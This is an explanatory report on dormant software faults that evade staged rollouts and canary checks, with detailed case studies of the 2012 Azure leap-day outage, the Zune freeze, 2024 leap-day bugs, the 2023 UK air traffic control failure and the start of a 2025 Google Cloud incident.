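# Software faults that wait for a trigger: why staged rollouts miss them, and what that means for rare AI misbehaviour

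## How staged rollouts work and what a dormant fault is

A staged rollout releases a software change to successively larger parts of a system, with checks between the stages. Companies that run large online services use staged rollouts to catch a bad change while it affects only a few users. The method depends on the change causing trouble early, but some software faults do nothing until a particular date, input, setting or level of load triggers them. If the trigger doesn't occur during the rollout, the change passes every check and the fault reaches every machine, where it can stay inactive for weeks or years.

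### Fault, error and failure

Engineers who study dependable systems distinguish between faults, errors and failures, though people often use these words interchangeably in everyday speech. The most useful definitions here come from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues. A failure is an event in which the service that users receive departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error, which means that somebody has to investigate and decide what the cause was.

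An invented program of three lines makes the difference concrete. An online shop uses it to price an order:

```
price = base_price
if weight > heavy_limit:
    price = price + surcharge["heavy"]
```

The first line takes the normal price. The second checks whether the parcel weighs more than a limit, which the shop has set to 100 kilograms in a separate settings file. The third looks up the surcharge for heavy parcels in a table and adds it. But the programmer misspelled the table entry as "heavey", so the lookup finds nothing and the program crashes.

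The misspelling is the fault. When line three runs and the lookup comes back empty, the program enters a wrong state, which is the error. The failure is the blank page the customer sees where the price should be. Only the fault exists until somebody orders a parcel of more than 100 kilograms.

Avižienis and colleagues call a fault active when it produces an error and dormant otherwise. This report calls the condition that makes a dormant fault active its trigger (their term, "activation pattern", refers to an input applied to a component). Most internal faults go back and forth between the two states. The shop's fault is briefly active when the program mishandles a heavy parcel, then dormant until the next one. Not every error causes a failure, since the program may overwrite a wrong value before anything uses it. A failure in one system can become a fault for another that depends on it.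 For example, if the pricing program crashes, the checkout page that relies on it may fail too.

Many engineers call a defect "latent" if it has not yet caused trouble, but the 2004 taxonomy uses "latent" only for errors that nobody has detected. "Dormant" is less likely to cause confusion as a term for the fault itself.

A dormant fault can be easy to reproduce. The taxonomy calls a fault "solid" if engineers can activate it reliably once they know how, and "elusive" if they can't. Most of the faults left in large, complex software are elusive, because they need a rare combination of internal state and outside requests. Some appear only when load exceeds a certain level. The shop's misspelling is solid, because the program crashes every time someone orders a heavy parcel, but it could still go unnoticed for years.

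Running many copies of a service gives little protection against this kind of fault. Spare machines help against broken hardware because hardware components mostly fail independently. But copies of one program share its faults, so a trigger that reaches all the copies can stop them all, which is called a common-mode failure. Avižienis and colleagues consider identical copies unsuitable protection against solid design faults and call for separately designed versions, which few companies would want to pay for across a whole service. Their taxonomy also includes dormant faults that somebody plants on purpose, such as logic bombs and timing bombs.

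### The stages of a rollout

Details vary between companies, but the order is much the same. Clare Liguori, an Amazon engineer, described one version in an article that Amazon Web Services (2021) submitted to the US standards agency NIST. A colleague first reviews the change, which is normally the last time a person has to look at it. Automated tests follow. Unit tests check small pieces of code in isolation and can simulate awkward events, such as an unexpected error from another service. Integration tests call the assembled service as a customer would. The tests run in copies of the service that customers do not use, the last of which is as similar to the real one as possible.

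The first real users of an update are often inside the company that made it. Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, has "canary regions", which are complete data-centre regions that host some of Microsoft's internal services and a small set of invited outside customers. According to Microsoft's *Advancing safe deployment practices* (2020), the invited customers make usage more varied and closer to that of ordinary regions. Next comes a pilot phase, which is still small but includes a wider mix of hardware.

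In software, a canary is the small first group of machines or users to receive a change. The name comes from the birds that miners took underground because gas overcame them before it overcame people. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's 2018 handbook on running large services, calls the rest of the service "the control" and treats canarying as a comparison between the two.

The chapter also gives an example in which a new version fails on 20% of requests. If engineers release it only to a canary that handles 5% of the traffic, the overall failure rate is 0.05 × 0.20, or 1%, and they learn about the defect with a twentieth of the failures a full release would cause. But a 1% overall failure rate may look like ordinary noise, so engineers have to measure the canary and the control separately.

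Amazon's canary is "one box", a single machine or its equivalent that serves at most about 10% of the requests in its region. If nothing goes wrong there, the change spreads through the rest of the region and then to other regions in waves. In Liguori's sample pipeline, the first wave is one quiet region and the second is one busy region. Three regions follow together, then up to twelve, then the rest.

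Between stages, the change has to "bake", or run for a while, because some damage builds slowly, especially if the service is under light load when the change arrives. Amazon Web Services typically waits at least one hour after each one-box stage, at least twelve hours after the first regional wave and two to four hours after each later one. The whole rollout takes four or five business days. Microsoft says the delay also exposes a change to both office workers, who come online in the morning, and gamers, who come online in the evening.

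While the change bakes, software monitors a set of health metrics, such as the share of requests that fail, response time and memory use. If one of them crosses a threshold, the deployment system automatically restores the previous version. The general rule in Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* is to "roll back first and diagnose afterward". Google suggests perhaps a dozen metrics at most, because strict limits on many metrics block good releases, and operators who get too many false alarms may ignore the canary or switch it off.

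Automatic rollback also has a time limit, which is a serious weakness against dormant faults. Amazon's alarm reverses a change only while the deployment is under way or baking. If a fault activates a month later, the alarm still pages an engineer but no longer triggers a rollback. The engineer must first work out what is wrong, and the previous version may well contain the same fault.

Emergency changes roll out faster. Microsoft can send a change to all of Azure at once to fix an extremely serious security hole. Amazon keeps the stages even in an emergency, but shortens the bake times and has its most experienced engineers review the change.

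### What a canary can detect

A canary gives warning of a fault only if the fault causes a failure before the bake time ends, under the canary's own traffic and settings. The failure also has to move a metric that a person or a program is watching.

Any one of these can be missing. A fault triggered by a date next year will stay dormant through any practical bake time. A fault that depends on heavy load will probably stay dormant if engineers deploy at a quiet hour, as Google warns. A version that undercharges every customer by a few pence causes many failures without changing the error rate or the response time. If the old version contains the same fault as the new one, the canary and the control both go wrong and the comparison shows no difference, so Google advises engineers to check absolute measures of service as well.

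The shop's program meets none of the conditions. Suppose the shop gives the three lines to 5% of its customers for a day, and none of them orders anything heavier than 100 kilograms. The canary's traffic doesn't contain the trigger, so line three never runs, no failure occurs during the bake time, and every metric is the same as if the programmer had spelled the table's name correctly. Baking for a week, or expanding the canary to half the customers, would help only if one of the additional orders happened to be over 100 kilograms.

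Amazon's engineers know that a canary without errors is weak evidence that a change is safe, so a pipeline can require a minimum number of requests, such as 100 calls to a given function, before the change moves on. The requests can all be of the same kind, so 100 orders for paperbacks would meet the requirement. Amazon sends the second wave to a busy region because there it is "highly likely that customers will exercise all the new code paths". This is reasonable for code that ordinary customers use every day, but it doesn't test a branch that no customer yet has any reason to reach.

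A tester could have found the misspelling by ordering a parcel of the right weight, but only if someone had thought to try it. Google similarly says that artificial traffic is good at running many different lines of code but poor at reproducing the many states of a live system. Tests are therefore better at catching faults that appear whenever a neglected line runs than faults that appear only if the line runs while the system is in a particular state.

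### Code and configuration

The weight limit in the shop's program is stored in a settings file, as such limits typically are. Google's *Configuration Design and Best Practices* divides a system into the software, the data it works with and the configuration, which people use to change the system's behaviour without rewriting it. Configuration exists largely because rebuilding and redeploying a program is too slow for engineers in the middle of an incident. The boundaries are blurred in practice, and settings files sometimes contain what amounts to code.

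A configuration change is often smaller than a code change, but one setting can drastically alter a system's behaviour. For example, a bad firewall rule can lock engineers out of their own machines. Google adds that configuration often exists in an environment that nobody has tested or can test. Microsoft warns that every configuration change carries some risk of activating a dormant defect in the code.

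Suppose the shop's managers decide to charge extra for anything over 20 kilograms. An employee changes one number in the settings file from 100 to 20, and the file goes to every server within seconds. Every order for a bookcase or a bicycle now crashes the program, even though nobody has changed it and it has run without problems for a year.

Configerator, the system that distributes settings at Facebook's owner, Meta, reaches more than a million servers in seconds, according to Meta's *Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale*. The company makes over 100,000 configuration changes a day, many of them automatically. Meta's *Limiting the Blast Radius* (2024) explains why some of these cannot wait even ten minutes for a check. Security settings are urgent, and so are the settings that add servers or redirect traffic when demand shifts, because a delay there can overload the infrastructure. Staging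 is also difficult because engineers built many older systems on the assumption that a new setting would appear everywhere at once. Those systems need rework before two regions can safely run with different values.

Configuration changes can still be staged. Amazon sends configuration through separate pipelines with the same safety mechanisms as code. Meta has a check that applies a new setting to one randomly chosen region, out of more than twenty, for about ten minutes and then compares that region's health with the others'. In one case, an engineer had set a timeout too low, which broke logins throughout the test region, and the check blocked the change before it reached other regions. But only about 5% of Meta's configuration changes went through this check early in 2024. The company raised the share to over 15% within a few months and does not expect ever to reach 100%.

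False alarms also create pressure to run fewer checks. Every automated check occasionally blocks a harmless change, so each added check makes a safe change less likely to pass them all. In a hypothetical example from Meta, a safe change has an 86% chance of passing three checks but only a 23% chance of passing six. Dropping the least reliable of the six raises that to 76%. Meta now skips unreliable checks automatically, and has since had one large incident that a skipped check might have caught. The number of changes will also grow. In the notice for *Trust But Canary* (2026), a podcast episode about configuration safety, Meta says that AI makes developers faster and so increases the need for safeguards.

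### Changes that passed and changes that skipped

A faulty change can reach every machine in two ways. It may have passed the staged rollout because the trigger was absent, or it may have skipped the rollout because it was urgent or because the company sent that type of change everywhere at once. The resulting outages can look identical from outside the company.

The remedies differ, though. If a change skipped the rollout and its fault activates immediately, a canary would probably have caught it, as the broken logins at Meta suggest. The company can fix its process by staging such changes and accepting the delay. If the change passed the rollout, more stages and longer bake times help only by making the trigger more likely to occur during the rollout. Otherwise, someone has to trigger the fault deliberately in a test or limit the damage the failure can do.

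A single outage can involve both. In the shop, the three lines of code passed their staged rollout, but the shop released the new weight limit without one. Had it tried the new limit on a few customers first, the crash would have appeared as soon as one of them ordered a bicycle, a year after the canary for the code had found nothing. Staging the second change would have given the shop another chance to find the fault in the first. This works only when the company itself releases the trigger. A company can't stage the arrival of a date, which reaches every machine at practically the same moment.

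## A date as trigger: the Azure leap-day outage of 2012

At midnight UTC on 29 February 2012, Microsoft's cloud platform, then called Windows Azure, could no longer start new virtual machines. A virtual machine is a simulated computer, and a cloud company runs several on each physical server and rents them to customers. The fault was a mistake in adding one year to a date. Microsoft later published a detailed account, signed by Bill Laing, which describes two outages, the first caused by this dormant fault and the second by a hasty repair.

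### One year after 29 February

Windows Azure grouped its servers into clusters of about 1,000. A program called the fabric controller ran each cluster. It placed virtual machines on servers, monitored their health and moved them if a server broke. It relied on two smaller programs, a host agent on every physical server and a guest agent inside every virtual machine.

The host agent had to send secrets to the virtual machine, such as the keys a customer's website needs for encrypted connections. To protect those secrets in transit, the guest agent first created a "transfer certificate" containing a public key. The host agent could encrypt secrets with this key, and only the guest agent had the private key needed to decrypt them.

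A certificate has a start date and an end date. The guest agent made each one valid for a year, and it calculated the end date by adding one to the year and leaving the day and month alone. On leap day this gave:

```
valid from: 29 February 2012
valid to:   29 February 2013
```

The second date doesn't exist, so the guest agent could not create the certificate, and it shut down.

The fault was activated only when a guest agent needed a new certificate on leap day. Virtual machines that were already running had their certificates and carried on as usual. An agent needed a new certificate only when a customer launched an application, added machines to an existing one or updated an operating system, or when the fabric controller moved a virtual machine off a broken server. Because of these moves, the fault could also affect existing machines.

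### How healthy servers came to look broken

The guest agent shut down without reporting an error, so the host agent received no message. The host agent waited 25 minutes, then reinstalled the virtual machine's operating system and restarted the machine. The guest agent then made the same calculation and failed again.

After three failures in a row, which took 75 minutes, the host agent reported that the server's hardware was faulty. This rule applied only to new virtual machines that had not yet run any customer's code. The designers reasonably assumed that a software problem at that point would produce an error message, so they took the lack of one to mean that the hardware had failed.

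The fabric controller then followed its repair procedure for broken hardware. It put the server into a state called "Human Investigate" and recreated all its virtual machines, even those that had been working normally, on other servers. Each recreated machine needed a new certificate, so its guest agent failed too. After another 75 minutes, the fabric controller could put those servers into the same state, spreading the effects of the software fault further.

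Microsoft's engineers had planned for a cascade of this kind. If too many servers in a cluster entered the Human Investigate state, the fabric controller stopped all automatic repairs and its own software updates there. The cluster could no longer recover from real hardware failures by itself, but the remaining virtual machines stayed where they were and engineers had time to work out what was wrong.

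The first clusters reached this limit at 01:15 UTC, 75 minutes after midnight. Developers identified the bug at 02:38. At 02:55 Microsoft switched off service management in every cluster worldwide, which it had never done before. Customers use service management to launch, update, stop and enlarge their applications. Applications already running didn't need it, and switching it off prevented customers who tried to add capacity from creating more machines that could not start. But it also meant customers could not change their applications, and most clusters did not get service management back until 13:23.

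### Why staging could not help

A fault like this one can activate on one day in 1,461. A five-day rollout that starts at a random point in the four-year cycle has roughly one chance in 290 of including a leap day.

Many clusters were partway through an update to new versions of the fabric controller and both agents when 29 February 2012 began. The rollout gave them no protection, because the old guest agent contained the same mistake as the new one. Servers still waiting for the update were as exposed as those that had received it, and a rollback would have restored an equally faulty version. Every cluster also reached 29 February at the same moment.

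The update did make the fault show up sooner. Updating a cluster forces many guest agents to create new certificates, so the clusters being updated reached the repair limit as quickly as the timeouts allowed, while the others deteriorated more slowly. Alarms in the updating clusters automatically stopped the rollout and alerted staff. This probably saved some time, but by then it was already leap day on every cluster.

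### The second outage

Microsoft sent out the corrected guest agent in stages. Engineers tried it in a test cluster and on virtual machines that ran some of Microsoft's own applications, then installed it in one production cluster. That worked, and at 10:11 they released it to the rest.

Seven clusters needed separate treatment because they had only just begun the interrupted update. Most of their servers had the old host agent and some had the new one. The engineers decided to return all the servers to the old host agent, with a corrected version of the old guest agent. They tried this combination on one server, where the virtual machines started and appeared healthy.

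An update to a cluster normally took many hours, because Azure changed only part of each customer's application at a time. This time the engineers felt confident enough to use what Microsoft calls a "blast" update, which changes every server at once. But their package contained the old host agent and the networking component for the new one, and the two were incompatible. Without that component, a virtual machine has no network connection. The engineers had not checked the network in their test on the single server.

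At 10:47 the blast update disconnected every virtual machine in the seven clusters, including those the leap-day fault had not affected. The clusters also hosted two services that other applications relied on, one for checking users' identities and one for passing messages between programs, so the disconnection affected customers elsewhere too.

The single server was a kind of canary, but nobody was measuring what broke. A slower release would probably have exposed the fault anyway, since customers in the first part of the cluster would have lost their connections immediately. Unlike the leap-day fault, this one came from a change that skipped its rollout, and it needed no special date to trigger it.

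Microsoft tested a corrected package, this time with network checks, and began installing it at 13:40 with another blast update. The seven clusters were largely working by 16:00, although staff spent the rest of the day repairing individual servers by hand. Microsoft gave the final all-clear at 10:15 UTC on 1 March, 34 hours after the first certificate failed. It credited all customers of the affected services with a third of their bill for the month, whether or not the outage had reached them.

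Microsoft promised better tests and code analysis for date errors. It also said it would make guest-agent failures raise an alarm immediately instead of after 75 minutes, change the repair system to distinguish software faults from hardware faults, and make it possible to disable parts of service management separately. The last three changes would limit the damage from any fault in the guest agent, including one nobody anticipated.

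### The Zune's 366th day

Microsoft had already had a leap-year failure on 31 December 2008, when the 30-gigabyte model of its Zune music player froze. About a million players stopped working, according to an estimate in the Los Angeles Times' *Surviving Z2K* (2009).

Princeton CITP's *Debugging the Zune Blackout* goes through the code responsible. The player stored the date as a number of days, counting 1 January 1980 as day 1, and used a loop to convert that number into a year and a day of the year. In the notation of the shop's program, the loop is:

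```
year = 1980
while days > 365:
    if is_leap_year(year):
        if days > 366:
            days = days - 366
            year = year + 1
    else:
        days = days - 365
        year = year + 1
```

Each pass of the loop removes one year's worth of days and moves on to the next year. When 365 days or fewer remain, the loop ends and the remainder is the day of the current year. On 31 December 2008, the loop removed every year up to 2007 and reached 2008 with 366 days left. Because 366 is more than 365, the loop ran again. 2008 was a leap year, so the program checked whether more than 366 days remained. They didn't, so it subtracted nothing and would have repeated the same check forever.

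A day earlier the remainder was 365 and the loop ended normally. A day later it was 367, so the program subtracted 366 and correctly arrived at 1 January 2009. Microsoft's *Advisory* (2008) therefore told owners to wait until the next day, let the battery run flat and recharge it. The model dated from 2006, so 2008 was its first leap year.

Microsoft confirmed only that the clock driver had a bug. A Zune owner found the loop in source code published by Freescale, the chip supplier. Hanselman, in *Back to Basics*, calls the explanation plausible but doesn't vouch for it. It is consistent with the player freezing for exactly one day.

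This code counts from 1980, a leap year, so by 2006 every line of the loop, including the leap-year branch, ran each time the player worked out the date. Microsoft's *Is your code ready for the leap year?* (2016), a guide for programmers, therefore seems too simple when it concludes that the branch "clearly was never tested". A test that checked only whether each line had run would have passed, so to find the fault the tester had to choose the 366th day.

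### Other calendar failures, and 29 February 2024

Failures on day 366 can do more harm than disabling a music player. On 31 December 1996, control systems at aluminium smelters in New Zealand and Tasmania shut down at midnight, and the uncontrolled temperature of the molten metal caused millions of dollars' worth of damage. Leap-year bugs can cause failures in ordinary years too. The Microsoft guide also lists a 2010 failure of Sony's PlayStation Network, caused by software that treated 2010 as a leap year.

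Programmers knew these examples well by 2024, but leap day still caused failures in many countries that year. Self-service fuel pumps across New Zealand stopped accepting payment for about 14 hours. The payment software came from Invenco, which supplies about 1,200 sites, or 80 to 90% of the country's stations. Invenco's staff were puzzled at first, because the company had operated for 15 years without a leap-day problem. RNZ's *Finding issue behind petrol station leap day glitch took some 'head scratching'* (2024) reports that a recent software upgrade had introduced the fault, so Invenco's good record on earlier leap days applied only to earlier versions of the code.

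Software engineer Matt Johnson-Pint's *List of 2024 Leap Day Bugs* (Code of Matt, 2024) collects dozens of other reports. Card terminals failed at the Swedish grocery chain ICA. Street lights in Paris went out at midnight, and workers took several hours to turn them back on by hand. Two of the smaller entries describe almost exactly the same fault as Azure's. Phoenix, a set of tools for building websites, tried to create a certificate that would expire on 29 February 2025, and the financial software company Teller had a similar bug in its certificates.

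Code of Matt's *On the Life Cycle of a Leap Year Bug* explains why such faults survive. Most serious bugs are found within days or months of a release, while the programmer still remembers the code. A leap-year bug can go unnoticed for years, while other programs come to depend on the software and the programmer changes jobs. Even a leap day may pass without a failure if nobody uses the faulty function on that date. The fault then stays dormant for another four years, and people trust the software more than before.

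### Testing with the clock set forward

Engineers can test how a system will behave on a future date by setting its clock ahead. One virtual machine with its clock set to 29 February would have been enough to expose the Azure fault. The fault was reproducible, so the first attempt to create a certificate would have failed.

The simplest test is to change the whole computer's clock. Many engineers did this in 1999 to prepare for Y2K, the risk that programs storing only the last two digits of a year would mistake 2000 for 1900. At a US Navy base in California, they set the clocks to 11:40 p.m. on 31 December 1999 while a surveillance plane was in the air, then waited for the simulated new year. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Base's Y2K Fix Called a Success* (1999), no computers crashed.

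A Y2K test went less well at the Peach Bottom nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Analyses and simulations had found no problem, but when staff moved the clock forward, the main and backup monitoring systems both crashed and every screen went blank. The systems stayed down for seven hours, according to a message from an employee of the US nuclear regulator, reposted by Sunder (1999) in *Risks of testing a nuclear power plant for Y2K compliance*. Investigators blamed a technician who had set the test clock incorrectly. The episode is a good argument for testing on a separate copy, but a copy can also cause trouble if it isn't properly isolated. Networked computers synchronise their clocks with one another, and a contributor to the mailing list of NANOG, a group of network operators, warned that some Y2K testers had failed to keep the test clocks separate from the real ones.

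Setting a false date also breaks things that work correctly. Security certificates expire, and Kerberos, a common system for logging in to company networks, by default rejects a computer whose clock is wrong by more than five minutes. These false alarms take time to sort through and can stop a test before it reaches the code being tested. Some real faults also cause no error. A sales report covering "the last 365 days", for example, leaves out a day if the period includes 29 February, and a tester will notice only by checking the figures. For these reasons, Microsoft's 2016 guide advises against moving the system clock in most cases.

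The guide recommends a fake clock inside the program instead. Programmers write the software so that it always gets the time from one small component. In normal use that component reads the real clock, and in a test it returns whatever date the tester has chosen. The rest of the computer keeps the correct time, so logins and certificates still work, and the test can run every day. But programmers have to follow this rule from the start, because the test doesn't cover any code that reads the clock directly. That may well include code from an outside supplier, like the Zune's clock driver.

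The repairs are usually small. In *It's About Time*, Tiwari, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied 151 date and time bugs in open-source Python programs. More than half involved a wrongly constructed date, as at Azure, and most could be fixed by changing a few lines in a single function. The researchers think that tools which scan code without running it could find many of the common types. For now, the harder task is looking for faults on dates that seem far away, in software that works today.

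### 2028 and 2038

The next leap day is 29 February 2028, and the next 366th day of a year is 31 December 2028. Programs that treat every fourth year as a leap year will handle both dates correctly but get 2100 wrong, because it is not a leap year.

A different kind of date fault is due in 2038. Many systems store the time as the number of seconds since the start of 1970, in a format whose largest value is 2,147,483,647. The count will reach that value at 03:14:07 UTC on 19 January 2038. One second later, a typical counter will wrap round to a large negative number, which the software will read as a date in December 1901. Programs that calculate future dates reach the limit earlier. For example, a bank that calculates the final payment on a new 25-year mortgage has had to handle dates past the limit since 2013.

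Developers at openSUSE, which produces a version of the Linux operating system, have set a build system's clock forward to 2038 to see what breaks. DeMaio (2026), in *Open-Source Community Tackling Y2K38 Epoch*, reports failures in editors, compilers, version control tools and system components. Newer computers with larger counters are still somewhat exposed, partly because several widely used protocols send the time in the old format. One openSUSE developer routinely builds software with the clock set 16 years ahead, because some of it will probably remain in use that long.

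Some packages fail the project's future-dated tests only because they come with test certificates or cookies that will have expired by then. In 2023 the testers were still unsure whether running a complete system as if it were 2038 would take a simple clock change, their own time server or entirely new infrastructure. They will have to repeat the tests, because a programmer can bring the fault back into code that has already passed by storing a time in the wrong type of variable.

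## An input as trigger: the UK air traffic control failure of 2023

On the morning of 28 August 2023, one flight plan stopped the system that processed flight plans for most of the UK's airspace. The plan was valid, and the system had handled more than 15 million others over almost five years without a failure of this kind. The trigger was an unusual combination of codes in one airline's route from Los Angeles to Paris, and nobody could have looked it up in advance the way engineers can look up a leap day.

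The system belonged to NATS, the company that runs air traffic control over the UK. NATS did its own investigation, and a panel of four outsiders wrote the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) for the Civil Aviation Authority, the industry's regulator.

### Finding the UK part of a route

Airlines file their flight plans with Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across Europe. A plan describes the route as a series of waypoints, which are positions with short code names, and airways, which are fixed routes between them. The airline doesn't have to list every waypoint along an airway. Eurocontrol's computers add the missing ones and send each country both the airline's original and the fuller list.

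NATS receives the plan four hours before the aircraft is due to enter UK airspace. A program called FPRSA-R then extracts the UK part of the route and passes it to the computer that supplies the controllers' screens. NATS (2023) described the procedure in a preliminary report a week after the failure. The program first uses the fuller list to find where the aircraft enters and leaves UK airspace, then looks for those points in the original. An airline need not name the exit point, so if it is missing from the original, the program tries each later waypoint on the fuller list in turn until it finds one that the original also contains.

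Shortened to a few waypoints, the two versions of the Paris flight's route looked like this:

```
original:     Los Angeles, DVL, APSOV, GWC, (airway UN859), LGL, Paris
fuller list:  Los Angeles, DVL, APSOV, GWC, SITET, ETRAT, DVL, LGL, Paris
```

The aircraft would enter UK airspace at APSOV and leave it at SITET. The program found APSOV in the original. It didn't find SITET or ETRAT, because the airline had named only the airway that runs through them. The next point on the fuller list was DVL, the code for Deauville in northern France. The original also contained DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota, about 4,000 nautical miles away and almost seven hours earlier in the flight.

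The program compared only the letters, so it accepted Devil's Lake as the exit. This placed the flight's exit from UK airspace before its entry, leaving no route to extract. If Deauville's code had been unique, the program would have moved on to LGL, which appears in both versions, and the search would have ended normally.

The panel gives an estimate that more than 3,000 waypoints worldwide share a code with another. International standards require waypoints with the same code to be far apart to avoid confusion. The distance helps pilots tell them apart, but it doesn't help a program that compares only the letters.

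A shared code was also harmless in most plans. NATS, in its final report, lists six conditions that all had to hold:

- The route contained two waypoints with the same code.
- Both were outside UK airspace, one before it and one after it.
- The second was close to the exit point.
- The airline's original included the first.
- The original left out the second.
- The original also left out the exit point.

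If any one of these conditions had been absent, the system would have processed the plan. The same flight had operated before, but its exact track varied from day to day and had never produced this combination.

### The backup and the queue

The program treated the impossible route as a "critical exception", a last resort for errors it couldn't otherwise handle. It disconnected from the controllers' computer and went into maintenance mode so no wrong data could reach their screens. The backup took over immediately. It had its own equipment room, power supply and data feed, but it ran the same software, so when it received the same plan, it made the same calculation and stopped too. Both systems went down within 20 seconds of the plan's arrival at 08:32.

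This was a common-mode failure, so a third or fourth identical backup would have stopped in the same way. NATS and the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, told the panel that the backup was mainly for hardware or connection failures. Frequentis Comsoft agreed, with hindsight, that the design should have prevented the backup from receiving data that had just stopped the primary system.

Controllers still had flight information at first, because their computer always held data for the next four hours. But the data went out of date as flights changed, and staff had to type in the corrections. They could enter about 60 flight plans an hour, while the automatic system handled 700 to 800 in a typical busy hour. NATS therefore restricted traffic, first to 360 flights an hour from 11:00, then to 60 from 12:30 and 30 from 13:00.

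Meanwhile, engineers kept restarting the program without success. A separate message system sent it the plans and kept each one until the program confirmed processing it. The program always stopped before confirming the Paris plan, so the message system sent the plan again each time the two reconnected. The error log didn't identify the plan. Staff had set up a second queue to hold back new messages, and they believed nothing was reaching the program. They therefore ruled out a single bad plan as the cause and searched for a more complicated fault.

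It was a public holiday, and the specialist engineer was on call at home. Remote attempts to fix the problem failed, so the engineer drove in, arriving at 11:47. NATS didn't contact the supplier until 12:39, more than four hours into the failure. By 12:58 the supplier, which had built both systems, had shown NATS how to isolate the plan, although nobody yet knew why it caused the error. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27, almost six hours after it had stopped, and NATS lifted the last restrictions at 18:03.

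NATS had predicted 7,536 flights in UK airspace that day, but only 5,592 operated, and the failure delayed about 575 of those. Airlines probably cancelled more than 1,500 flights on the Monday alone. The Civil Aviation Authority estimates that the failure affected over 700,000 passengers, including about 300,000 whose flights were cancelled and 95,000 who waited more than three hours. Some passengers did not complete their journeys until the following weekend. The panel put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million. Neither investigation found any safety incident that resulted from the failure.

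### Five years of service

The faulty program was already handling all the flight plans when it failed, and NATS was not releasing any software that day. The case is still relevant to staged rollouts because the program had run at full scale for years, far longer than any canary release, without revealing the fault.

FPRSA-R entered service on 19 September 2018 and had processed 15 million plans by the time it failed, or roughly 8,300 a day. A canary that handled 5% of that traffic for a week would have processed about 3,000 plans. The system's time in service amounted to a trial some 5,000 times as large. That trial showed that the trigger was very rare, but it couldn't rule out the trigger appearing in the next day's traffic.

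The record is also weaker than it appears, because the software changed during those years. In June 2024 a NATS engineer rebuilt the 2018 version in a simulator and gave it the Paris plan. That version made the same mistaken search, but it detected that the exit came before the entry, sent the plan to staff for manual handling and carried on with the next one. In 2021 the supplier rewrote much of the code to allow more flexible routes in the upper airspace run from Prestwick, in Scotland. The new version lacked this check, so the fault, which had existed since 2018, could stop the system only from 2021 onwards.

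NATS added these findings to its final report and argued that the probability of failure was unchanged, since the earlier versions had never received such a plan either. This is fair as a point about how often the trigger occurs, but older software processed some of the 15 million plans, and those plans are not evidence of how the 2021 version would behave. Similarly, the supplier of New Zealand's fuel pumps had built its good record on earlier leap days with earlier code.

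NATS tested the 2021 version on more than 400,000 flight plans before accepting it. Some contained shared codes in other arrangements, but none met all six conditions. NATS says the combination was extremely difficult to predict and, correctly, that nobody can test every combination. But under its own design document, the program was supposed to ignore a matching code that came before the aircraft entered UK airspace. That rule would have prevented the failure, but the supplier accidentally left it out of the code.

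To check that one rule, a tester would have had to invent a plan in which an earlier waypoint could be mistaken for the exit. That plan would have been very close to the one that stopped the system, so the tester didn't need to foresee the Paris flight. The panel said it would have expected both companies to test whether the code did what the document required.

### Stopping or setting one plan aside

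NATS defends the decision to make the program stop. Controllers rely on flight data to keep aircraft apart, so a wrong route on a screen could be dangerous. The program can't determine whether an unexplained error affects one plan or many, and if it continues, it might send out a series of wrong routes. Stopping also sets off an alarm that brings in an engineer. The supplier gave another reason for stopping. Later messages amend earlier ones, so discarding an original plan may corrupt the updates that follow.

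The panel discussed this with NATS at length and still concluded that the system should have set the plan aside and carried on with the others. Staff already corrected by hand the few plans that the program rejected on an ordinary day. NATS accepted in its preliminary report that removing the one message would have been better. Stopping kept one doubtful route away from controllers, but it also created risks by cutting off the supply of good routes while aircraft already in the air continued towards the UK. NATS kept those aircraft safe by severely restricting other traffic.

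NATS told the panel that the program could not have passed this plan to staff, because the error interrupted the checks that would have removed the plan from the queue. In the 2024 test, the 2018 version did pass the same plan to staff, which weakens that argument. But that version could do so only because somebody had written a check for an exit that came before the entry, so it never reached an unexplained error. When nobody has anticipated an error, it is still reasonable to worry that it may affect many plans.

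As a compromise, the program could set aside the first plan that causes an unexplained error and stop only if several more do the same within a short time. Azure's fabric controller had a similar limit in 2012, when it stopped automatic repairs once too many servers in a cluster appeared broken. The program would also have to hold back any later messages about the same flight to address the supplier's concern. A single bad plan would then require a few minutes of typing, and a fault that affected every plan would still stop the system quickly.

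### What the panel recommended

The panel made 34 recommendations, 14 of which concern passengers' rights and treatment. It clearly favoured quarantining but did not include it in the recommendations. It asked NATS to review how it makes sure that suppliers' programs work as specified, and to explain which of its systems have backups that run different software. NATS has such backups for its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio. It said the main obstacle elsewhere was the cost of developing and approving a second program. Neither NATS nor the supplier knew of another air traffic service that had developed a second program for flight plans.

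Other recommendations would shorten a failure or reduce its effects. The panel wanted airlines and airports to get earlier warnings, and the whole industry to rehearse major failures regularly. It also asked NATS to match on-site engineering staffing to the amount of air traffic. NATS estimated that having specialists there at all times would require 102 more staff and cost £11.5 million to £16.9 million a year. The panel accepted that this might not be justified all year round, but saw a case for it in the busy summer months.

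Some of the panel's recommendations were for the regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA). The CAA had not audited the changes to FPRSA-R, including the 2021 rewrite, largely because it thought they were unlikely to endanger aircraft. The panel said the CAA should give more weight to lost capacity when choosing which systems to audit. It also recommended stronger financial incentives for NATS, because NATS expected a penalty of only about £1.8 million for missing its 2023 delay targets.

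On the night of 18 September 2023, NATS installed a permanent fix that stops the program from looking for an exit before the entry point. This removes the fault that the Paris plan triggered, but it doesn't protect the system from other faults that end in a critical exception. After the 2024 test, the Civil Aviation Authority said it would work with NATS to make sure FPRSA-R keeps running when it meets errors nobody has specified in advance.

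## Code that was rolled out but never ran: Google Cloud in June 2025

The code that crashed Google's cloud platform on 12 June 2025 had not run once during the rollout that put it on Google's servers, whereas the UK's flight-plan program had handled millions of plans before one stopped it. Google published a full incident report the next day. Ventrata, a customer whose online checkout failed during the outage, has a copy on its status page, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

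### A policy with blank fields

Programs use Google's cloud services by sending requests through interfaces called APIs. Before a service answers, a program called Service Control checks that the sender has permission and is within its quota, the limit on how much of the service it may use. Each region runs its own copies of Service Control, which read the rules for these checks, called policies, from a database in the same region.

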